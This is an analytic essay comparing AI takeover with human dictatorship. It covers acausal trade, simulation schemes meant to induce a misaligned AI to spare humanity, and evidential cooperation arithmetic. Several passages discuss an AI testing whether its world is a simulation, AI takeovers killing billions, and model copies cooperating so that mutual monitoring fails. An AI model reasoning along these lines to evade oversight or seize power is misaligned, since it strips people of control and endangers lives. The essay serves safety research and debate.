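1. The successful humans use their future wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI can't distinguish them from reality. If necessary, real planets under a false sky would serve.
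2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the humans watch what it does. They want it to bind itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and to do so before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real.
3. If it does this, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to live on.

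A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider the probability, p, that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gains 10p planets on average and loses 1 − p, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare humanity when p is above 1/11, about 9%. Some readers doubted that people can bind their future selves to such a scheme, and one compared it with a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that a child who solemnly promised only a hundred-millionth of his future money would usually keep his word. Another commenter thought that an AI unsure of the outcome would put the chance that people keep their promise at one half, which raises the threshold for p to 1/6.

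Matolcsi admits that humans in luckier worlds would simply be giving up planets to save humans in unluckier ones. A total utilitarian should dislike giving up ten planets to save one. He is willing to make this trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and more planets elsewhere would not satisfy that concern.

The deal could be much larger if the AI's own wants were limited. An AI that cared only about its own survival could build a successor that served humanity and protected the AI, then hand power to that successor. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that did this. A simulated AI that only spared people would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that did neither would have at most a 25% chance. But the AI might prefer to keep the universe, simulate its own early life many times and reward all its copies. Matolcsi doesn't know which option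 it would choose.

Letting people live would again set the AI back mainly through delay. By Ord's figures, each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and Matolcsi allows for up to one part in 100 million in case expansionist aliens are closing in. Those offering the trade would then have to give more than that fraction of their own resources, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would care to raise one part in ten million.

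Several commenters thought the simulations were a distraction, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should care about how likely humans were to win and how much they would give it, and the number of simulated copies affects neither. A commenter also pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi answered that giving away planets uses more resources than running simulations, and that an AI with linear values would not outbid humans who were willing to give ten planets for one. He still wants the simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason as an ideal trader would.

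Soares doubted that anyone would have enough resources to make such a trade. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the universe into branches, and humans might survive in some branches but not in others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may not know which outcome is already nearly certain. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, humans survive in only one branch for every 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22) where they fail. That is roughly the number of stars in the reachable universe, so survivors who gave up everything could offer about one star for each lost branch.

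Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that history is more sensitive to chance than this, because small random events decide who is born and who falls ill. If one safety researcher's career lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, a single chance event before that person's birth can change the odds by vastly more than one part in 2^75. Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they happened fifty years earlier. He had meant the figure for people in the last moments before an AI kills them. There are more survivors whose history split from ours long ago, but they are less like us and have many more lost worlds to care about.

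His other objection was that the survivors offering the trade could not find us. They can easily imagine plausible civilizations that failed, but it's much harder to identify the ones that really existed. They also don't know whether the AI that killed a given civilization wants paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Trades aimed at the wrong AIs would seem to give the right one no reason to cooperate.

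Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant. Suppose a thousand kinds of AI goal are equally common, and the civilizations offering the trade reward cooperative AIs drawn at random from the same range. AIs with any given goal can then expect a share of the rewards equal to their share of the takeovers. If all the AIs give up one planet for every ten that these civilizations provide, AIs with each goal gain more planets overall than they give up, even though no civilization identified a particular world lost to AI. While negotiating a bet with Matolcsi on the question, Soares conceded that his argument about finding us was wrong.

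Soares still prefers to think of the arrangement as a sale to aliens. An alien civilization that met the AI could openly buy its captive humans, without any simulations, by offering more resources than keeping them requires. Thinking of it as a sale makes it easier to ask who the buyers would be and what they would want. Some might be honouring a bargain that humans would have kept in their place, and Soares now accepts that the share of such buyers is not negligible. Others might buy people on a whim and treat them strangely. He therefore expects any future that humans got this way to be weird rather than nice, and he still mainly expects oblivion after a takeover.

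In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI might spare people because it cared slightly about them, or because aliens or distant civilizations would compensate it. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people from the expansion at 20%, which gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

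Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Small trade offers would do little to prevent some of these deaths. An AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals might kill billions because this made victory more likely, and it would not risk losing the universe in exchange for a few planets. Greenblatt also notes that someone might offer an AI something in return for harming humans, as a threat against whoever cared about them. He thinks this would probably be worse for the victims than death.

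A critic objected that caring slightly about something is different from spending a slight fraction of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and an AI with linear values might always have a better use for 20 galaxies than sparing one small planet. Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant one strong enough to make the AI give up the resources needed to spare people. The objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI would spare people out of mild kindness. It is much weaker if the AI gets something in return, because an AI with linear values will take any deal from which it expects to gain more than it gives up.

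An AI with a reason to spare the people alive at the time would be far better for them than one without. Sparing them would barely change the long-run comparison, since the AI would still control all but about a billionth of the space.

### Which gains a human ruler would share

Distant civilizations that care about what happens near Earth would do so whether a human or an AI was in charge. They could offer a human ruler the same terms as an AI, provided the ruler wanted something they could supply. For example, a ruler devoted to a religion or an artistic ideal might be glad to see it flourish on the far side of the universe. That ruler could gain much the same from trade as the AI, so these gains would largely cancel when comparing AI takeover with human rule.

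A human ruler who wants palaces and obedient subjects is harder to trade with. The ruler could give up nearly every galaxy without missing it, but would gain nothing in return from a palace beyond the cosmic horizon. Simulators could still reward a ruler who might be living in a simulation, for instance with a longer life outside it. This would be similar to Matolcsi's offer to an AI that wants only to survive.

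In the earlier illustration, which left out trade, an AI's use of space was worth 0.2 and a wasteful ruler's was worth 0.3. If trade adds 0.1, in line with Greenblatt's 10%, and only the AI can trade, the two are equal. If both can trade, the ruler is again ahead by 0.1. Even with the extra 0.1, the AI's use of space is worth less than the 0.47 it would be worth if aliens settled two thirds of it, and those aliens could presumably trade too. Greenblatt thinks that even humans who never reflected carefully on their values would add some value through trade with agents who had. A ruler's gain would also depend on how competently they bargained and whether they wanted things that many others want.

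Acausal trade to secure humanity's survival would make little difference under human rule, because a ruler would usually keep at least some people alive anyway. Distant traders might instead offer a cruel ruler something to stop tormenting people. Most traders would value that more than one more galaxy used for any purpose, but a ruler who enjoyed cruelty for its own sake might demand a lot in return.

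Threats could count against human rule, because a blackmailer targets whatever the victim cares about. Kokotajlo warns that if an AI with good values ended up in fights across the multiverse, we might wish we had built a paperclip maximizer. A blackmailer would threaten a paperclip maximizer by offering to destroy paperclips, which hurts nobody, but to threaten a ruler who loved their family or their people, it would offer to create minds like those of the loved ones and make them suffer. A completely selfish ruler would be a poorer target, since they wouldn't care what happened to strangers they could never see.

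The paperclip maximizer could do more harm as the blackmailer, because it would be willing to create suffering to get more paperclips. A decent human ruler would refuse to make such threats, though someone who had used terror to take over the world might not.

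## Whether a human ruler would cooperate with distant civilizations better than an AI

Acausal trade can lead a ruler to make things it doesn't care about. A ruler who cares even slightly about something that many distant agents also value might make it without any trade, because the ruler's choice is evidence about what those agents will choose. An AI or a human ruler could do this, but they may not be equally likely to.

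Most people want some things for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but care much more about their own lives. Christiano calls such things moral public goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies the idea to a future in which people decide what to do with galaxies they will never visit. The economist Milton Friedman described the underlying problem in 1962, when he wrote that poverty relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it, so people might all be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

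### Why a dictator buys no consensus goods

Forethought distinguishes idiosyncratic goods, which only one agent values, from consensus goods, which many different agents value at least a little. Simulations of oneself are idiosyncratic, while new civilizations full of happy people might be a consensus good. In Forethought's example, each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the person's spending on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on consensus goods. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics matters less than the last. The other two goods never lose their appeal. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

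| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensus goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dictator** | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| **10 billion people acting separately** | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| **10 billion people acting together** | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x) to the dictator's utility, where x is the number of dollars already spent on them. This falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400, and beyond that point a dollar adds more utility if spent on simulations. A dollar spent on consensus goods adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², however much money the dictator has left, so the dictator never buys any. People acting separately, with $10,000 each, reason the same way.

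If all 10 billion people agree to spend their money the same way, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into consensus goods. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Everyone then spends $100 on basics and the rest on consensus goods, which raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. Each person would still prefer to keep their own money while the others paid, so Forethought favours taxes over voluntary deals.

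### How distant agents could change a dictator's mind

A dictator has no equals on Earth to make such an agreement with, but evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could have the same effect. Let W be the number of agents, including the dictator, whose choices correlate with the dictator's and who share the consensus value. Let O be the number of correlated agents who share the dictator's idiosyncratic value. Only exact copies of the dictator would want simulations of this particular person, so O is much smaller than W.

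When the dictator spends a dollar on simulations, O agents do the same, which is worth 0.025 × O to the dictator. When the dictator spends it on consensus goods, W agents do the same, which is worth 5 × 10⁻¹² × W. The dictator should therefore switch when

W/O > 0.025 / (5 × 10⁻¹²) = 5 billion.

Because both values are linear, the dictator switches abruptly from buying no consensus goods at a ratio of 4.9 billion to giving up simulations entirely at 5.1 billion. The dictator also can't expect to free-ride, because keeping the money is evidence that the others will keep theirs.

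The count has to weight each agent by how strongly its choice correlates with the dictator's. If every copy is certain to choose as the dictator does, but each of the other agents is only one percentage point more likely to make a choice if the dictator makes it, the dictator needs 500 billion of the others for every copy. Some dictators would not care even about simulations that their copies made elsewhere. For them O is 1, because nobody else can supply what they want.

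The threshold depends on how selfish the ruler is. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and somewhat plausible that they will value them a few billion times as much. It suggests that the ratio of W to O could be far higher than even a few billion, perhaps above 10³⁰.

But the authors disagree about the size of this ratio, because they disagree about how closely an agent's way of making decisions is tied to its idiosyncratic values. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, the ratio is smaller than a simple count suggests. The ratio starts so high, however, that the difference in correlation has to be very large to matter here. If each stranger's correlation were only a billionth as strong as each copy's, 10³⁰ would shrink to 10²¹, still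 far above the threshold. The objection succeeds if the correlation with people who want other things nearly disappears, or if the ruler's pet cause is common across the universe, which makes O large.

### The same arithmetic for an AI

Forethought's example is about people, but the same reasoning should apply to a misaligned AI that puts any weight on a widely shared good. Suppose an AI values paperclips a trillion times as much as flourishing lives, wherever either exists. It should switch to creating flourishing lives if the correlated agents that value such lives outnumber those that share its preference for paperclips by more than a trillion to one.

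This partly answers the earlier objection that someone who slightly likes apples still spends the whole fruit budget on peaches. A person who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents should buy apples if each one bought leads strangers to supply more than a hundred others. However, an AI that puts no weight on flourishing won't switch at any ratio, and only trade could persuade it to create any flourishing.

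An AI may also face a less favourable ratio than a vain dictator. Suppose 10²⁰ agents who value flourishing correlate equally with each ruler. The dictator has a million exact copies, so the ratio is 10¹⁴. The AI values paperclips, as do 10¹⁵ other AIs, so its ratio is only 100,000. If both rulers value their own project 5 billion times as much as flourishing, only the dictator switches. A ruler with very self-centred wishes therefore switches more easily, as long as they also care a little about something universal. If alignment failures on different planets nearly always produced the same goal, as Bostrom thinks possible, few misaligned AIs would switch.

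### Which ruler is more likely to switch

There is better evidence that humans can hold the necessary values than that AIs can. Finnveden points out that some people care about what happens everywhere, which shows that an evolved species can come to do so. AIs might not have universe-wide values by default. Davidson, however, expects a misaligned AI to pursue goals that people would recognise, in which case it would probably give at least some weight to things that people value.

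Caring even slightly about strangers can be enough for a ruler to cooperate with distant civilizations, so whether a ruler is saintly or mostly selfish matters less than whether they care about strangers at all. The people most willing to seize the world may well not care at all.

There is some evidence about how AI approaches decision theory. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if a predictor that is nearly always right predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only box B get $990,000 on average and players who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only box B. Causal decision theory recommends taking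 both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and, whatever box B contains, taking both yields $1,000 more.

DTBench, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 537 questions about cases like this. According to Epoch AI, 407 have correct answers and 130 measure a model's own attitudes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models that understand decision theory better agree with evidential decision theory more often. Both understanding and agreement increase when a model does more computation before answering.

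Models can cooperate with distant agents without fully accepting evidential decision theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models current in early 2026 and found that they took one box but chose to smoke in the smoking case described earlier. That combination fits theories such as functional decision theory, which can also support this kind of cooperation.

However, training could make an AI less likely to cooperate. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal decision theory because it selects actions that cause high reward. Suppose developers train a model on the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, pair its attempts at random, and reinforce those that score above average. If half the attempts cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 2.5. The model therefore learns to defect, even though every attempt would score higher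 if all cooperated than if all defected. Training of this kind made the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 favour causal decision theory more, even in abstract discussion.

An AI's answers to puzzles are weak evidence of what it would do with galaxies, but they suggest that a very capable AI would take the argument for ECL seriously. A human ruler with good AI advisers would hear the same argument, but many people would find it bizarre to give up galaxies because of what doing so indicates about aliens, and nobody could make a dictator take the argument seriously.

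The same disposition could make an AI takeover more likely. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards evidential decision theory might cooperate better with copies of themselves, even without direct interaction, which might make it harder to use them to monitor one another. An AI that cooperated well with distant civilizations might therefore have seized power partly because its copies worked together so well against people.

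If Finnveden is right that human choices are better evidence about evolved aliens than about misaligned AIs, a human ruler's choices would correlate most with those of other evolved rulers, and an AI's presumably with those of other AIs. The evolved rulers seem more likely than the AIs to value something that people would also value, such as the absence of suffering. But if a human ruler left the decision to AI advisers, it might correlate mostly with other AIs' decisions, although it would still be based on the ruler's values.

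Some invented numbers show how these differences could offset one another. To switch to a good use of space, a ruler must care at least slightly about that use wherever it happens, accept the argument for ECL, and let the number of matching agents affect how it uses its resources. Suppose a human ruler has an 80% chance of meeting the first condition, 25% the second and 50% the third, and that these chances are independent. The human then has a 10% chance of switching. An AI with chances of 30%, 70% and 90% has about a 19% chance.

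Suppose space devoted to a good consensus goal is worth 0.8, and a ruler who doesn't switch to that goal is worth 0.3 if human and 0.2 if an AI. Human rule is then worth 0.35 and AI takeover about 0.31. But if the chance that a misaligned AI cares at all about anything good were 50% instead of 30%, AI takeover would be worth about 0.39. The ranking therefore depends heavily on this chance.

### When matching doesn't change what a ruler spends

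The arithmetic assumes that rulers buy more of a good when they get more of it for each dollar, but Forethought points out that people often don't. Someone who learns that a charity does far more good than they had thought rarely gives it a much larger share of their income. Such people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral goals, however much good each dollar does. They might do this because the selfish and moral parts of their character in effect bargain over the budget.

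A ruler like this who gave 5% of space to consensus goods would do so with or without distant partners. A linear AI would give less than that if it were just below the threshold, and far more if it were just above it.

Finnveden similarly doubts that ECL would make him much less selfish, because he feels that learning how large the far future could be has already moved him about as far from selfishness as abstract arguments about the stakes can. ECL might move a self-absorbed dictator even less, although an AI that calculated expected value more literally might respond to it fully.

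Forethought also considers diminishing returns to both kinds of goods. Suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all their idiosyncratic spending. If a hundred people with equal wealth act separately, they spend about 0.01% of their total wealth on consensus goods. If they coordinate, they spend half. A dictator with the same total wealth spends about 1%, because one person runs out of urgent wants sooner than a hundred people do. If ECL makes each unit the dictator spends on consensus goods 100 times as effective, the dictator also spends half. If it makes each unit 10,000 times as effective, the dictator spends 99%.

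A human ruler with limited wants might therefore do some good with space without accepting any unusual decision theory. If one galaxy satisfied all of a dictator's personal desires, even a faint preference for happy civilizations over empty space would be enough to determine how the dictator used the rest. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would want to use every galaxy to make them.

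This is an advantage for human rule, but not every dictator has limited wants. Forethought expects extremely rich people to spend mostly on linear wants, because they quickly get enough of everything else. A dictator who wanted endless copies of themselves, or the largest possible monument, would be as insatiable as the paperclip maker. A dictator with limited wants and no concern for anyone else might leave the remaining galaxies unused.

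A ruler's moral concern can also be entirely local. If a dictator cares only about the people of one country on Earth, W is 1 however many agents think alike. ECL then gives the dictator no reason to cooperate with distant civilizations, and the same is true of an AI that wants only a high reward signal for itself. Finnveden suggests that many people's values are partly local and partly universe-wide, in which case ECL applies only to the universe-wide part. How much weight that part gets would then depend on how a ruler settles conflicts between their own motives.

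### Consensus goods that nobody should want

Even a ruler who cooperates with distant civilizations may not do anything good. People might cooperate to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which Forethought considers worse than no cooperation, or to keep vast regions as nature reserves, which it values at zero. It also mentions sadism and nothingness as possible shared goals. If a cruel aim were common enough, ECL could lead a dictator to give up harmless simulations to pursue it.

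A ruler also might not choose the most widely shared good. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of simulations at 1, a benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a good that everyone shares at 0.0001. If 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people are fellow nationalists, cooperating with them is worth 10 million (1 billion × 0.01) for each unit the nationalist gives up. Cooperating with everyone is worth 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001), so the nationalist chooses to cooperate with the smaller group.

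An AI could make the same choice. Suppose it cares mildly about efficient industry and a hundred times less about happiness. If, among agents whose decisions correlate with the AI's, at least a tenth as many value efficient industry as value happiness, the AI gains more by cooperating on industry, and people would see little value in the result. Forethought worries that civilizations capable of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might mostly share preferences for survival, growth and knowledge, because these are useful for almost any goal. Misaligned AIs seem especially likely to share these preferences. A human ruler would probably share more of people's ideas about happiness, but would also be more likely to share their desire for revenge.

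If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants, many different minds might give them at least some weight. A coalition including aliens of every kind would then be more likely to find these truths than a coalition of humans, who might favour humanlike minds even if other minds could flourish more. In that case, an AI whose main goal was worthless might still do well by joining a broad coalition.

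### Whether an AI would make fewer mistakes

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson gives a different reason for trusting an AI with these decisions. He argues that people are more likely than an AI to do "massively dumb (and harmful) things" when dealing with threats, simulations, commitment games and inventions that could destroy the civilization that makes them. He thinks an AI would have to be extremely smart to seize power, so it would avoid these errors. He calls this a very big deal.

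The argument is plausible for errors that intelligence alone can prevent. Anthropic's results support it a little, since stronger models understand decision theory better. But an AI might seize power through skill at hacking and manipulation while still confused about distant agents, and might not yet know which questions to avoid.

Davidson accepts that good AI advice could close the gap, and a ruler who took over the world with AI would presumably have excellent advisers. The difference therefore depends on whether the ruler would listen. Someone who had seized power against all warnings might trust their own instincts too much, punish advisers for unwelcome answers, or tell them to be agreeable. They might also make a commitment out of pride before consulting anyone, and advice that comes afterwards may be useless.

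Suppose, for illustration, that a human ruler has a 50% chance of ignoring the advice, and that ignoring it brings a 10% chance of a disaster that reduces value by 1 on the scale used earlier. The expected loss is 0.05, half of the wasteful ruler's original lead of 0.1 over the AI. If the ruler ignored advice only 10% of the time, the loss would be 0.01. Making an adviser frank and hard to silence would be much more valuable to its designers than making it slightly cleverer.

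Competence also serves whatever goals an agent has. An AI that wants paperclips gets more of them by negotiating perfectly with distant civilizations, which doesn't benefit anyone who doesn't want paperclips. Other people gain from its skill only when mistakes would have hurt them too, as in a war or when a threat is carried out, or when its partners ask for something good in return. If an agent is cruel, competence makes it more harmful. Davidson's point therefore favours AI takeover mainly because an AI's competence reduces the risk of disasters that nearly everyone would regret, and a cautious human ruler could reduce that risk too.

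### Norms among advanced civilizations

Nick Bostrom's case for taking distant civilizations into account relies less on calculating gains. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whichever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole. They might be ancient civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

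The host might care about places it can't reach, and could influence them much as partners in acausal trade influence each other. Bostrom thinks we should make any superintelligence a good cosmic citizen, one that respects whatever norms the host's members share, cooperates widely and doesn't insist on getting its own way. It might still be free to use some of its resources as it liked.

A superintelligence would be better than people are now at working out what the host's norms are and why it should follow them. Bostrom infers that the host may want us to build one if it would be reasonably cooperative. But a human ruler with an obedient superintelligence could discover the same norms, which weakens the apparent case for an AI ruler.

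Bostrom's distinction between prudential and moral reasons is more useful for comparing the rulers. Any competent AI should obey the norms if doing so is in its interest, and so should a human who takes good advice. But if obeying them is only morally right, a ruler will do so only if it has moral motives. A misaligned AI might have none, and someone ruthless enough to take over the world might have very few. Bostrom also notes that some of the prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty, such as not knowing how one's power compares with others', so a ruler that learned more might stop cooperating.

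Bostrom suggests that it may be technically easier to give an AI goals that a modest amount of resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what people want. If so, developers who expect to fail at alignment could still make an AI takeover less harmful to other civilizations by giving the AI modest goals. Such an AI might treat those civilizations better than an ambitious human ruler would, even if neither shared humanity's values.

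Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to cooperation of this kind, calls a related idea acausal normalcy. Critch argues that trading with one distant civilization at a time is inefficient. A civilization would do better to ask what most others would reward, much as a ruler who practises ECL looks for consensus goods, and better still to ask which norms they would all support. Each civilization could reason about the others' arguments without simulating them, and Critch thinks human moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time.

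Respect for boundaries is Critch's main example of a norm that very different civilizations might share. Cells have membranes, people have skin and homes, and countries have borders, so almost any living thing or society would understand asking for consent before crossing a boundary. On a cosmic scale, respecting boundaries would mean not visiting inhabited planets uninvited and not filling other civilizations' space with copies of oneself.

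Both rulers have already broken a norm like this by seizing power. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and people often ignore simpler versions that they have known for thousands of years. A ruler who has taken over a planet is also not used to needing anyone's consent. The best reason to start asking for it may be the possibility that others far more powerful exist elsewhere. An AI would probably find it easier to take that possibility seriously than a dictator surrounded by flatterers would, but it might also work out sooner when ignoring it was safe.
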